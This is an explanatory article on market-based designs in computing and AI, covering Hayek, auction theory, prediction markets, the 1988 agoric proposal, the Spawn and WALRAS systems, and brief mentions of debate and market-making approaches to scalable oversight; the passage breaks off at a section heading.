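# Market-structured AI designs, from agoric computing to market-making oversight

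## What prices can do inside a computer system

A market-structured AI design is a computer system in which programs, machines or AI models coordinate by paying, bidding or betting. Most computer systems use a central scheduler or planner instead. Computer scientists have tried markets since the 1960s, at first to share time on expensive machines and much later to divide work among language models. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have since adapted markets to train a model to predict what a human judge would think after hearing every relevant argument.

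Here, an agent is a program, machine or model that acts on its own information and can hold, earn or spend credit. An internal price is an amount of real or artificial money that agents in the same system pay each other for resources, services or the right to act.

### Hayek's argument

Most of these designs rest on an argument that the economist Friedrich Hayek made against central planning of national economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that the facts a planner needs never exist in one place. Individuals hold them in fragments, and many concern passing local circumstances, such as an idle machine, a surplus stock, or a steamer about to sail half empty. These facts go stale quickly, and they lose their use when averaged into statistics for a central board. Decisions therefore have to rest with the people on the spot, but those people don't know how their choices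 affect everyone else.

Prices fill that gap. Hayek illustrated this with tin. If a source of supply disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes more expensive, so its users economise and some switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive too, as do the substitutes for those. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, and hardly any of them know what happened or need to. Hayek compared them to an engineer watching a few dials.

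He did not claim that the adjustment is perfect, and he thought it worked less well the more rigid prices became. He also granted that a single mind with all the facts could conceivably reach the same solution. His case rests on there being no such mind, so it doesn't automatically carry over to software. An operating system on one machine has access to much of the information about what happens there. If a scheduler already has the facts, a market only does extra work to collect them again. The argument is stronger where the agents run on different machines, belong to different owners, or differ in ways that nobody can observe from outside.

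Miller and Drexler's *Markets and Computation* (1988) applied the argument to computer systems, proposing "agoric" software in which programs trade services and computing resources. The argument needs at least three assumptions to hold there.

Agents have to know their own costs and what a resource is worth to them. A manufacturer who uses tin knows roughly what it is worth in his own factory, but a language model may be unable to estimate reliably whether it can finish a task or how much computation the attempt will take, in which case its bid conveys very little information.

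Agents also have to own what they sell. Miller and Drexler thought programmers had already partly established such ownership through encapsulation, the rule that one piece of a program cannot directly read or alter another's contents. This rule works much like a property right. The remaining step was to extend ownership to processor time and memory, so that each piece of software pays for what it uses.

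Finally, agents have to face competition. If only one program can supply a service, the price may reflect how badly other programs need the service rather than what it costs to provide.

Trading also adds overhead, because computing bids and keeping accounts both take time. Miller and Drexler accepted that for small enough transactions this overhead would cancel any gain.

### Three jobs for a price

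Systems called "markets" use prices for quite different purposes. The simplest is to allocate a scarce resource. If ten programs bid for a processor that has room for three, the price rises until only three are still bidding.

A price can also decide which agent acts and who gets the credit. Suppose several agents bid for the right to take the next step in a long task, and a reward arrives only at the end. If each agent is paid according to how useful its step was to later agents, its balance becomes a running estimate of its contribution. Computer scientists use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the final result.

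A price can also represent a belief. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 62 cents, the price seems to imply a 62% probability of that event. Nothing needs to be rationed, and nobody needs to act on the price.

If prices do one of these jobs well, that is only weak evidence that they will do the others well. For example, an auction can allocate processor time very well among agents whose probability estimates are worthless.

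### Auctions

The usual tool for rationing and choosing is a sealed-bid auction. The highest bidder wins and pays either its own bid (a first-price auction) or the second-highest bid (a second-price auction). The economist William Vickrey worked out the difference in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, and the second-price form is now often called a Vickrey auction.

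Suppose two programs, A and B, could both use the same hour of processor time, which is worth 10 credits to A and 7 to B. Under the second-price rule, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. If both bid their true values, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3. If A had bid 8, it would still have paid 7, and if it had bid 6, it would have lost the hour and the gain. B could have won by bidding 11, but it would have paid 10 for an hour worth 7 to it. Bidding one's true value is therefore safe whatever the other program bids, because a program's own bid determines only whether it wins.

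Under the first-price rule, A would gain nothing by bidding 10, since it would pay all 10. To profit, it has to bid less than the hour is worth, which economists call bid shading. How much less depends on what it expects B to bid. Vickrey solved a simple version in which each program's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, independently of the other's. If B always bids half its value, a bid of *b* from A (up to 5) wins with probability *b*/5. If the hour is worth *v* to A, its expected profit is (*v* − *b*) × *b*/5, which is greatest at *b* = *v*/2. The same reasoning applies to B, so when both bid half their value, neither gains by changing its bid. With *N* bidders the fraction becomes (*N* − 1)/*N*, so ten bidders would each bid nine-tenths of their value.

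In the example, A would bid 5 credits and B 3.5, so A would still get the hour, but for 5 credits. The seller gets less than the 7 credits of the second-price auction only because the two programs happen to have these values. Averaged over all the values they might have, the seller gets 3⅓ credits under either rule.

The rules differ more in what bidders need to know. A bidder in a first-price auction has to predict how its rivals will bid, while in a second-price auction it needs to know only its own value, which is an advantage if the bidder is a simple program. First-price auctions can also give the hour to a program with less use for it when the bidders are unlike each other, because one may bid much further below its value than another.

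Truthful bidding depends on several conditions. Bidders must not collude, since B could bid zero and let A have the hour for nothing. The seller must not be able to submit fake bids, since a fake bid of 9.99 would make A pay almost the hour's full value. Bidders must also have what economists call private values, meaning that each knows what the item is worth to it and would learn nothing relevant from the others' estimates. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls this setting rare in practice in *Improvements to Auction Theory and Inventions of New Auction Formats* (2020), its background paper for that year's economics prize. It gives the example of a tract that may hold oil, where each company would revise its own estimate after seeing a rival's geological tests. Two AI models bidding to repair the same software fault seem more like the oil companies, since one model's low confidence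 may be evidence that the fault is hard to fix.

Repeated auctions also cause trouble. Vickrey considered two identical items sold one after the other, the first by sealed second-price auction, to *N* similar bidders who each want only one. Because a loser can still win the second item, the best first-round bid is (*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1) of the bidder's value, or half with three bidders. Agents in a computer system that holds an auction every few seconds are constantly in a similar position.

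When agents sell their work, everything runs in reverse. The lowest offer wins, and under the second-price rule the winner receives the second-lowest offer.

### Prices as probabilities

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 62 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to make 8 cents by buying, and a trader who puts it at 50% expects to make 12 cents by selling. Their trades move the price until supply matches demand.

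The price at which a prediction market balances need not be any trader's probability, or even the average one. Manski raised this objection in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), and *Prediction Markets in Theory and Practice* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) gives his example in numbers. Every trader risks exactly $100, and a $1 contract trades at 66.7 cents. A buyer's $100 pays for 150 contracts. A seller risks only 33.3 cents on each, so $100 covers 300. The market can balance only if there are twice as many buyers as sellers. The price then shows that two-thirds of the traders put the chance above 66.7%, but it doesn't determine their average belief.

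How closely a price matches traders' average belief depends on how much each trader stakes. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006), the same two economists assume traders with logarithmic utility, for whom a given percentage change in wealth always matters equally. At price π, a trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* buys *y*(*q* − π)/(π(1 − π)) contracts, where a negative number means selling. Total purchases equal total sales when π is the average belief, weighted by wealth. If one trader has $300 and believes 80%, and another has $100 and believes 40%, the price settles at 70 cents. Under other common assumptions about risk, the price usually stays close to the mean belief, with the largest gaps near 0 and 1. Weighting by wealth may make the price more accurate if accurate traders grow richer over time.

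Prices are calibrated if events priced at 62 cents happen about 62% of the time. Their record is good in busy markets and patchy elsewhere. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied the 2024 US elections with trading data supplied by the exchange Kalshi. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. In the presidential race, Kalshi and three other large markets scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and the leading poll-based models between 0.241 and 0.252. But that race had only one outcome, so any forecaster who gave Donald Trump a higher chance was bound to score better. The market also beat the two poll-based models with Senate forecasts across nineteen contests, which is better evidence. In 24 House districts where traders staked under $250,000 in total, a poll-based model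 did better, scoring 0.192 to the market's 0.241.

Prices in busy markets can also be systematically biased. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes over 353 million trades and found that political prices were too close to 50%. A week before the result, a political contract priced at 70 cents had about an 83% chance of paying out. Weather prices in the final two days were instead too extreme.

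A simpler problem is that traders in a thin market may find nobody to trade with. A market maker, which can be a program, always quotes a price at which it will trade. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) builds one from a scoring rule, a formula that rewards forecasters according to the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The program posts a starting probability, which each trader may change. Once the outcome is known, a trader who changed the probability receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced.

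With a logarithmic score, a trader who moves the probability from 50% to 80% earns ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, if the event happens and loses 0.92 if it does not. A trader who believes the probability is 80% expects to earn more from this move than from any other. The intermediate scores cancel when the payments are added up, so the program can lose at most ln 2, about 0.69, on a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%. The scheme also works with only one trader, in which case it amounts to paying a forecaster for accuracy.

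### Scalable oversight and debate

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot easily judge. The usual ways of training a model on human judgement depend on a person being able to recognise a good answer. People cannot do this when the answer is a long proof, or a plan with a flaw too subtle for them to spot. In one market-based proposal, Evan Hubinger's "market making", a model predicts the judge's final view while another searches for arguments that would change the prediction.

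Debate is an older method and the natural one to compare it with. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) have two models each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge needs to follow only this line of argument, because each model has an incentive to expose the other's weakest point. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test in each setting.

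### The comparison that counts

A market that works may still not be worth building if a simpler rule would do as well with the same agents and the same amount of computation. For a shared computer, that rule might be a queue. For a group of AI models, it might be a central router, a single program that assigns tasks without bids. For an oversight scheme, it might be debate between the same models or a judge working alone.

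An experiment in *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) shows how easy the comparison is to get wrong. Six language models bid for 50 software-repair tasks, and the market solved 29. A single model in the same set-up solved 24, but the market had six models to draw on and used about a third more computation. When Fradkin and Krishnan kept all six models and replaced the bidding with a central router, the router solved 27 tasks and a fresh run of the market solved 23. The difference between the two market runs, under nominally the same conditions, was larger than the difference between the market and the router.

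## The agoric open systems proposal of 1988

Mark Miller and Eric Drexler set out their proposal in three papers published in the same 1988 book. Miller was then a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Drexler, at MIT, was already writing about nanotechnology. *Markets and Computation* makes the general case for agoric systems. *Incentive Engineering* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) presents designs for selling processor time and storage. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) compares markets with biological ecosystems and with an earlier AI program that evolved its own rules.

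In an interview published by Agoric, a company he later co-founded, Mark Miller recalled that he and Eric Drexler were imagining computers of the distant future, built with nanotechnology and many orders of magnitude more powerful than today's. They thought central planning would fail at that scale.

### From private data to private resources

The idea of treating encapsulation as a property right came from a conversation in which Miller explained encapsulation to Drexler, who replied that it sounded like Hayek's argument for property. Hayek thought that separate ownership lets people who know nothing of each other make plans that don't conflict. Encapsulation similarly lets each programmer rely on data that nobody else's code will change, so components written separately still work when combined.

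The papers apply the rule to access as well as data. A program can reach another only if it created that program, received a reference to it in a message, or had the reference from the start. Computer scientists call this capability security. For example, a program with no reference to a database cannot even send it a request.

Many operating systems used a round-robin scheduler, which gives every running process an equal turn, so a program could get more processor time by splitting into more processes. Suppose four programs each get a quarter of the processor. If one splits into five processes, those five together get five-eighths of the time, and each of the other programs drops to an eighth. *Markets and Computation* treats this as overuse of a common resource. If programs had to buy processor time, splitting would gain nothing, because the five processes would share one program's money.

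*Comparative Ecology* gives an example of what can go wrong without such a rule. EURISKO, an AI program by Douglas Lenat, evolved rules of thumb that rated one another for "interestingness", and the ratings determined how much processing each rule received. One rule reached the top rating just by listing itself as a creator of anything the other rules rated highly. Miller and Drexler proposed replacing the ratings with a currency that no rule could create. Rules that only paid each other would run out of money because they also had to pay for processing. This would stop rules from rewarding themselves, although a useless rule could still survive by deceiving a paying customer.

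### An auction for processor time

When a processor is sold in the obvious way, by auctioning each short slice of its time, a waiting program cannot raise its bid, because raising a bid takes processor time. If the going price stays above its first bid, the program will never run.

*Incentive Engineering* solves this with bids that rise automatically. The auction house runs several "escalators", each of which raises its bids at a fixed rate. A program chooses an escalator, may add a starting bid, and gives the auction house access to an account. Before each slice, the auction house compares the highest bid on every escalator. The top bidder runs and pays the second-highest bid. If its account cannot cover its own bid, the auction house moves it to a stationary escalator with a bid equal to the money it has left.

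Suppose ten programs use an escalator that raises their bids by 2 credits per slice, and twenty use one that raises them by 1. A program's bid resets to zero after it runs. Together the bids rise by 40 credits per slice, and since programs eventually spend what they bid, the price settles near 40. A program on the fast escalator reaches that price after about 20 slices and gets a twentieth of the processor, while one on the slow escalator takes about 40 slices and gets a fortieth. If every program uses the fastest escalator with no starting bid, the auction reduces to a round-robin scheduler.

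An upper limit on starting bids guarantees that a program won't wait forever if it bids on the fastest escalator and can keep paying. Its bid passes that limit after a known time, after which no new bid can overtake it. The auction also takes little computation, because the work of placing a bid grows only with the logarithm of the number of bids waiting.

Drexler and Miller chose the second-price rule because it gives bidders an incentive to bid their true value, though repeated auctions weaken that incentive. They point out that a program that isn't in a hurry can save money by choosing a slow escalator, which raises its bid gradually, because the bid will tend to win when the price is low.

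### Rent for storage

Storage works differently because programs hold on to it. In *Incentive Engineering*, landlords own the storage and rent it out. A landlord accepts the highest bids first until one is too big for the remaining space, and that bid sets the rent for everyone in the next period. No single request may exceed about 1% of the total, so at least 99% of the storage is in use if demand is high enough. Tenants pay in advance, and the landlord evicts those who cannot pay.

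A service that many programs use can pay its rent from its fees. A service that programs rarely use but may need badly can charge them a retainer, a regular fee for staying available. Drexler and Miller's example is a program that holds plans for coping with an asteroid impact. A client can promise to pay whatever it costs to keep a service, or only up to a set limit.

Rent also clears away unused data, a task programmers call garbage collection. Ordinary garbage collectors follow the references between pieces of data and delete whatever no running program can reach. This is hard when the data is spread over machines with different owners. If three files on three companies' machines refer to each other in a circle, and nothing else refers to them, each company sees a reference from outside and keeps its file. One known remedy is to move all three files onto a single machine, where the circle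 is easy to spot, but companies that don't trust each other may refuse to hand over their files.

Rent removes the circle of files without anyone having to find it. Suppose each of the three files has 10 credits and owes 2 credits of rent per period. The files can charge each other retainers, but that only moves the same 30 credits around. The landlords collect 6 credits each period, so after five periods the files have no credits left and are removed.

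Sharing the cost of a useful service is harder, because each client that needs it has an incentive to let the others pay the retainer. *Incentive Engineering* therefore treats retainers as investments. The service adds a surcharge to every use and divides the proceeds among the clients who paid the retainer, in proportion to what they paid. Suppose two clients each pay 10 credits, and the service charges an extra 1 credit for each of the next 20 uses. The first client makes 15 of those uses, so it pays 15 credits in surcharges and gets 10 back. Its total cost is 15 credits and the other client's is 5, which matches how much each used the service. Setting the right surcharge depends on predicting future use, and much of the paper analyzes how to get honest predictions from clients.

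The design also carried a serious risk of deleting data that a program still needed. A service that runs short of money alerts its clients, which may have to alert their own clients, until the request reaches someone who can pay. If that takes too long, the landlord may delete the data. Eviction is safer if it moves data to slower storage instead. Drexler and Miller called the delay the greatest problem with the alerts and left it unsolved. They also conceded that the scheme has far more overhead than ordinary garbage collection, and suggested it only for large programs and databases.

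### Business agents and reputations

Most programs are too simple to negotiate over rent. *Markets and Computation* proposes giving them business agents, separate programs that handle prices and contracts for many clients at once. For example, software can store a lookup table in several ways, some using more memory and others more processing. A programmer normally chooses one when writing the code, but a business agent could choose according to current prices, and switch if memory became expensive or a better method went on the market. The agents would compete for clients, and programs that relied on bad ones would tend to lose business.

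Clients also need to know which services to trust. A bad reputation does little if a service can return under a new name, so the paper relies on good reputations, which nobody else can claim if identities cannot be forged. A new service could earn trust by leaving a deposit that it would lose if it performed badly. Reputation services would buy from sellers anonymously and sell reviews of them, much as restaurant critics do.

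The proposal does not eliminate fraud or monopoly. Miller and Drexler argued that encapsulation could make theft impossible in software. Banning fraud, however, would require a system to interpret every promise one program makes to another, so they relied on buyers to be cautious. They suggested building markets without any protection against monopolies and economic slumps and observing what happened.

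### One request, with invented prices

Suppose an engineer asks a design program to check a bridge and gives it 50 credits. The program's business agent finds two stress-analysis services, one charging 30 credits and the other 40. For 1 credit, a reputation service reports that the cheaper one often returns its results late. The agent chooses the 40-credit service and opens an account for it containing exactly that amount, which limits what the engineer can lose.

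The analysis service buys ten slices of processor time at an average of 2 credits each, and pays 4 for memory and 6 to consult a materials database. These costs come to 30 credits, which leaves 10 for the service's author. The database spends 4 of its 6 credits on rent, returns 1 to the clients that paid its retainers and keeps 1. The engineer has spent 41 credits and has 9 left.

Prices also affect whether the service keeps the result. Suppose other clients ask for the same analysis five times a day, and repeating it would cost 30 credits each time. Storing the result is worth up to 150 credits a day. If the rent for storage rises above that, the service should delete the result and recompute it when someone asks. The service needs no information about why memory became expensive, which is the advantage Hayek saw in prices.

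If the engineer owned the machine and all the software, the credits would only circulate inside the machine. The engineer could still see which parts of the work used the most credits, but would have to decide whether that information was worth the accounting overhead.

### What existed in 1988

Miller and Drexler had designs and arguments, but no working agoric system. They published code for storage alerts with *Incentive Engineering* but had not run it. *Comparative Ecology* includes a small simulation, without prices, in which cooperative and cheating strategies compete over many generations.

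The best evidence in the three papers that simple programs could trade came from other people's experiments. In laboratory auctions, human traders who could only make and accept bids quickly reached the prices that economic theory predicts, even though they knew nothing about each other's preferences. Spencer Star had obtained similar efficiency with software traders that followed simple rules. These results suggest that trading does not require much intelligence. Neither the experiments nor the three papers tested whether a computer would run better with a market than with an ordinary scheduler.

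Interest in the idea spread. Lavoie, Baetjer and Tulloh, in *High Tech Hayekians*, describe an "Agorics Project" that economists and computer science students began at George Mason University in 1989. Other researchers soon built and tested a computational market called Spawn.

### Why few people adopted it

*Markets and Computation* gives several reasons why agoric systems did not already exist. Programmers had found other ways to manage larger programs, so they had no urgent need for markets, and small systems did not justify the expense. Academic programmers already had a reason to share useful software, because it improved their reputations. This explanation was reasonable in 1988, but computer networks have since grown enormously, and very little software is traded the way Miller and Drexler imagined.

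The overhead of small transactions explains part of this, since a program may call another millions of times a second. *Markets and Computation* addresses the problem with the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why companies exist, which is that people inside a company can work together without negotiating a price for every task. Small programs could likewise form "firms" and trade only with programs outside their own firm.

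*Incentive Engineering* adds a way to charge small programs without recording everything they do. The system checks at random moments which program is running and charges only that one. If it checks once every 1,000 slices of processor time on average and the price is 2 credits per slice, it charges 2,000 credits at each check. A program that uses 1% of the processor is running at 1% of the checks on average, so it pays an average of 20 credits per 1,000 slices, the correct price for the ten slices it used. Charging this way adds little overhead, but someone still has to write software that makes good use of the prices.

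Cheap hardware makes that work harder to justify. If an engineer spends a week teaching a program to respond to storage prices, the change has to save more than a week's pay. *Markets and Computation* criticizes the waste of leaving most computing equipment idle, and notes that an idle resource would be priced close to zero. But at that price, the owner of a mostly idle computer has little to gain from a market. This objection is weaker in a large data centre, where a small percentage saving can be worth a lot of money.

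Splitting a program into profit-seeking parts can also make it less efficient. Suppose a system has only one copy of a valuable table, and each lookup costs 1 credit to provide. If the table's business agent charges 5 credits, a program that values the answer at 3 will do without it, although both could have gained from a price of 2. A programmer who owns both can avoid this by merging them. The same reasoning favours merging the result with the other programs that use it, until the owner's whole system has no internal market left. By Coase's argument, this need not go on forever, because different owners cannot merge their software so easily. The argument also suggests that markets belong mainly between organisations.

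Miller largely accepted this point in the Agoric interview. Inside a company, he said, programs already report how urgent their work is, and a scheduler uses those reports as a simple substitute for prices. The company can discipline anyone who abuses the system, so it doesn't need real payments. Strangers who share a machine have no common boss, so they need a robust way to sell resources, mainly to prevent terrible results, even if it never produces the best ones. Some companies do use internal prices, however. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes an auction for computing quotas inside Google.

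An interviewer asked whether AI might make central planning better than markets, citing Google's use of a DeepMind system to cut its data centres' cooling costs by 40%. Miller replied that ordinary programs had never tried to manage temperature or power, so the system had replaced poor planning rather than competed with a market. He also thought that smarter participants would make the planner's job harder, because they would have more knowledge that they could not pass on. This second point is a fair objection to comparing a modern planner with simple traders, but it doesn't settle which would do better if both improved.

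The case for markets is strongest for trade between strangers, which also needs the most security. Miller said that the 1988 papers assumed secure electronic money and tiny payments without really exploring how to provide them. *Markets and Computation* acknowledges that no programming language for open networks yet allowed programs to own and trade processor time. Charging for each use of a program was also difficult, because customers might copy it and stop paying. The paper proposes preventing this with a sealed computer that would erase its decryption key if anyone tried to open it.

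Security has remained a problem. The Foresight Institute, introducing a later talk by Miller, said the infrastructure people use to cooperate has "extremely bad security". But missing security cannot fully explain why the design was not widely adopted. Amazon began renting servers to strangers by the hour in 2006, using ordinary bills and keeping customers' software apart, so large purchases of computing became common without most of Miller and Drexler's design. Trade between the small components inside a program did not follow, because pricing adds the most overhead there and a single owner can usually control them directly.

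### What survived

Miller came to think that property rights had to come before prices, and most of his later work was on those rights. He developed E, a programming language based on capability security. In 2007 he joined the committee that sets the JavaScript standard, where he worked to make a secure version of the language possible. *What's Next*, an introduction to Agoric's software, compares a capability to a car key. Whoever holds the key can drive the car or lend the key to someone else, but forging one is impractical. The older method of controlling access gives each file a list of the people allowed to use it.

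Capabilities can also represent financial rights. A program that holds an option to buy something at a fixed price can sell that option to another program, which can then use it in a further contract. This is one kind of smart contract, an agreement that software carries out. Dean Tribble helped design the first smart contracting system, AMiX, well before blockchains existed, according to the podcast episode *Mark Miller & Dean Tribble*. He later co-founded Agoric with Miller.

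Blockchains, which keep shared records on many computers without a central owner, eventually gave strangers a way to pay each other through software. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, charges users a fee called gas for the computation they request. In an interview, Miller mentioned Ethereum as a system that has to sell its resources reliably because it is open to everyone. He also said that Agoric planned to use the 1988 escalator auction to schedule work on its own blockchain.

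## Spawn and market-oriented programming

Miller and Drexler published designs for markets in computing resources in 1988 but did not test them. Within five years, two research systems had implemented such markets. Spawn auctioned time on real workstations. WALRAS calculated the prices at which supply would equal demand and used them to solve planning problems.

### How Spawn sold idle time

Office workstations sit idle for much of the day. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) describes a system built at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre that let people sell this idle time to colleagues with large computations to run.

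Each idle workstation runs its own second-price auction for its next slice of time. Slices lasted 60 seconds in most of the experiments on real machines. The auction closes just before the current slice ends, and the winner has the machine to itself for the whole of the next one. A sole bidder gets the time for free. Tasks that belong to the same program can register as "friendly" so that they don't bid up the price against each other.

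A Spawn task that needed more time could keep its machine as long as it paid the going price. This right mattered because Spawn could not pause a task or move it to another machine. If a task ran out of money, Spawn stopped it, and the program had to recover as best it could.

The system was designed mainly for programs that split into many tasks running at once. Each program receives money at a steady rate set by human administrators, and the money flows down a tree of tasks. A task that creates other tasks can divide its income among them in any proportions, but it cannot create money. A program therefore gets no extra money by splitting, as Miller and Drexler had intended.

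Suppose a program receives 6 credits per second and splits them equally among six tasks. If a machine costs 1 credit per second, all six can run. If other programs arrive and the price doubles, the program can afford only three machines at a time. It uses fewer machines when the price rises and more when the price falls, without a central scheduler.

### Processor time followed the money

Waldspurger and colleagues tested Spawn with Monte Carlo simulations, which average the results of many independent random trials and so are easy to divide among machines. On one to nine machines, a single program ran at about 90% of the speed the same machines could reach without Spawn. Doubling the time slices to 120 seconds cut the overhead from 10.3% to 7.6%. Most of the overhead came from keeping detailed logs and loading programs from a single file server, not from the auctions.

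In the next experiments, several programs competed for processor time. On networks of 6 and 12 real workstations, each program's share of the time stayed reasonably close to its share of the funding. Larger networks were only simulated. With 36 machines, three programs with 62%, 31% and 6% of the funding got 68%, 26% and 6% of the time. With 64 machines, programs with 50%, 33% and 17% of the funding got 52%, 31% and 17% of the time.

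An urgent program could also get most of the network's processor time, though not immediately. Two programs were already running on six machines when a third arrived with 70% of the total funding. It won its first auction 155 seconds later and then held about 60% of the processor time until shortly after its funding ended.

Average prices were predictable. In one experiment, programs on six machines received 6 cents per second in total, so each machine should have earned 1 cent per second. The measured average was 0.98 cents, with a standard deviation of about 13%. In another, a new program doubled the total funding, and the average price doubled within a few rounds of auctions.

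These results are good evidence that funding can serve as priority across many machines, but much weaker evidence for Hayek's argument that prices gather scattered knowledge. In the tests of competing programs, each task bid all the money it had for the next available slice. The average price therefore reflected how much money the administrators had put in and how many machines there were, both of which a central scheduler could have looked up.

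Prices also became more uneven as the network grew. In the larger networks each machine dealt with only four neighbours, so a task could easily miss a cheap machine further away. Paying only for tasks on the cheapest machines removed the lasting price differences in a 12-machine network. But in simulations with 16 machines, the spread in machines' earnings fell to 13% of the average after 25 slices, while with 64 machines it was still about 25% after 50 slices.

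### Why Waldspurger dropped the auction

Waldspurger and colleagues also studied a single auction repeated many times, with three bidders that received $1, $2 and $3 per round. The price swung between $3 and $8 because a losing bidder keeps its money and bids more in the next round, until it wins and its balance drops. As with Drexler and Miller's escalators, the average price matched the money coming in, which was $6 per round. The bidders won in the ratio 3.43 to 2 to 1, fairly close to their funding ratio of 3 to 2 to 1.

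If an auction gives each bidder roughly its share of the funding, a scheduler can hand out those shares directly. Waldspurger and colleagues proposed this, and *Lottery and Stride Scheduling* (Waldspurger, 1995) developed the idea. Each program holds tickets. In lottery scheduling, the operating system draws a ticket at random before each slice of processor time, so a program with three of the six tickets gets half the time on average. Stride scheduling instead runs each program at regular intervals, so the same program would run in every second slice. Waldspurger's prototypes had about as much overhead as the ordinary schedulers they replaced.

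The auction was therefore unnecessary for dividing a processor in fixed proportions, but it may still be useful when users know something the scheduler doesn't. *Tycoon*, a paper on a later market for shared computers, argues that proportional shares do not get users to reveal how much their tasks are worth. For example, two users with equal tickets get equal time even if one has a deadline in an hour and the other has none until next month. In an auction, the second user could save money by waiting. Spawn's test programs had no such differences in urgency.

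The Spawn experiments also lacked a comparison with an ordinary scheduler on the same machines. Waldspurger and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by Ferguson, Yemini and Nikolaou (1988), in which jobs bid for processors and communication links. The market performed about as well as traditional methods, and in many cases better, but the simulation had only nine identical processors, and the jobs were independent.

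### Calculating prices before anyone trades

Wellman's *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (1993) uses markets to make plans. The designer describes a planning problem as an artificial economy, with goods, consumers that want them and producers that turn some goods into others. Wellman's program, WALRAS, then looks for a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good when each agent chooses what is best for it at those prices. The quantities the agents choose are the plan. Under standard assumptions, no other plan would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

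The nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, after whom the program is named, described a way to find such prices that economists call tâtonnement, or "groping". An auctioneer announces prices, and agents report how much they would buy or sell. The auctioneer raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything in surplus, and nobody trades until the prices settle. In the usual mathematical version, each new price is

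*new price* = *old price* + α × (*demand* − *supply*),

where α sets the size of the steps.

In WALRAS, each good has its own auction. An agent sends the auction a demand curve, which states how much it would buy at each possible price if all other prices stayed the same. The auction then moves directly to the price at which supply equals demand. A new price can make agents' bids for other goods outdated, so the agents revise them, and the process repeats until prices stop changing.

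Suppose programs A and B want time on two kinds of machine. There are 10 hours available on fast machines, at a price of *f* credits per hour, and 16 hours on slow ones, at *s* credits. The programs' demands are:

| | Fast hours wanted | Slow hours wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 12 − *f* + *s*/2 | 10 − *s* + *f*/2 |
| Program B | 8 − *f* + *s*/2 | 10 − *s* + *f*/2 |
| Total | 20 − 2*f* + *s* | 20 − 2*s* + *f* |

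The prices of fast and slow machine-hours both start at 4 credits. The programs' total demand is 16 fast hours but only 10 exist, so the auction for fast machines raises its price to 7, where demand is exactly 10. Some demand then moves to slow machines, and their auction raises its price from 4 to 5.5. Demand for fast machines rises again as a result, which pushes their price to 7.75. The slow price then rises to about 5.88 and the fast price to 7.94, and the adjustments continue towards 8 for fast hours and 6 for slow ones. At those prices, program A gets 7 fast hours and 8 slow ones, while program B gets 3 fast and 8 slow.

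The older rule would also reach these prices if its steps were small enough. With α at 0.25, the first shortage of 6 hours would raise the fast price by 1.5 credits. With α at 1, the fast price would go from 4 to 10, back to 4 and then to 16, while the slow price became negative.

Timing can cause similar swings. When Wellman made all the agents revise their bids at once, they reacted to the same old prices and overcorrected together. He avoided this by having them bid in random order.

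### The transport problem

Wellman tested WALRAS on a small transport network with four locations and seven one-way links. One shipper had to move 10 units of cargo from location 1 to location 4, and another had to move 10 units from 4 to 1. Both had to pass through location 2. From there, each could send cargo directly to its destination or detour through location 3, and both detours used the link from 2 to 3.

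The links become congested, so each extra unit costs more to move than the last. Moving *x* units from location 2 to location 3, for example, costs 2*x*² + 5*x* in total. The cheapest plan sends about 2.14 units of each shipper's cargo through location 3 and costs 1,136 in total.

In Wellman's first version, the shippers divided the cost of each link in proportion to their use of it. Each sent 2.86 units through location 3, and the total cost was 1,143. The shared link carried about 5.7 units, and the shippers paid its average cost of roughly 16 per unit. But a small increase in traffic would have added almost 28 per unit to the total cost, because it would also have made the existing cargo more expensive to move. The shippers overused the link because they did not pay for all the congestion they caused.

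Wellman then added a profit-seeking carrier for each link, which buys transport resources and sells space on the link. Each carrier takes the price as given, so it expands until carrying one more unit would cost as much as it would earn. The price of a link therefore equals the cost of carrying the last unit, including the congestion it adds. Shippers moved some cargo off the shared link, and the total cost fell to the minimum of 1,136. WALRAS was within 10% of the correct cargo movements after 36 bidding cycles and within 1% after 72.

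The carriers also made a large profit, 378 out of the 1,514 that shippers paid them. Wellman returned this profit to the shippers in equal shares. Without that refund, the shippers would have paid much more than in the first version, even though the plan was more efficient.

In a third version, Wellman added middlemen that bought space on connecting links and sold complete journeys. Each shipper then needed to know only the price of its own journey, and no agent dealt with more than three goods. The result was still the cheapest plan.

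The experiment showed that changing who owns a resource can change the plan a computational market produces, and that separate agents can find the best plan without seeing the whole network. It did not show that markets are a better way to plan transport. The carriers saved only about 0.6%, on a network so simple that Wellman could have found the answer with a few equations. The version with middlemen also behaved almost identically to a distributed routing algorithm that Robert Gallager published in 1977, which made no reference to markets. Wellman expected markets to be easier to extend to new problems, but he called this speculation. His 1993 program also only simulated a distributed system on one processor.

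### When prices settle

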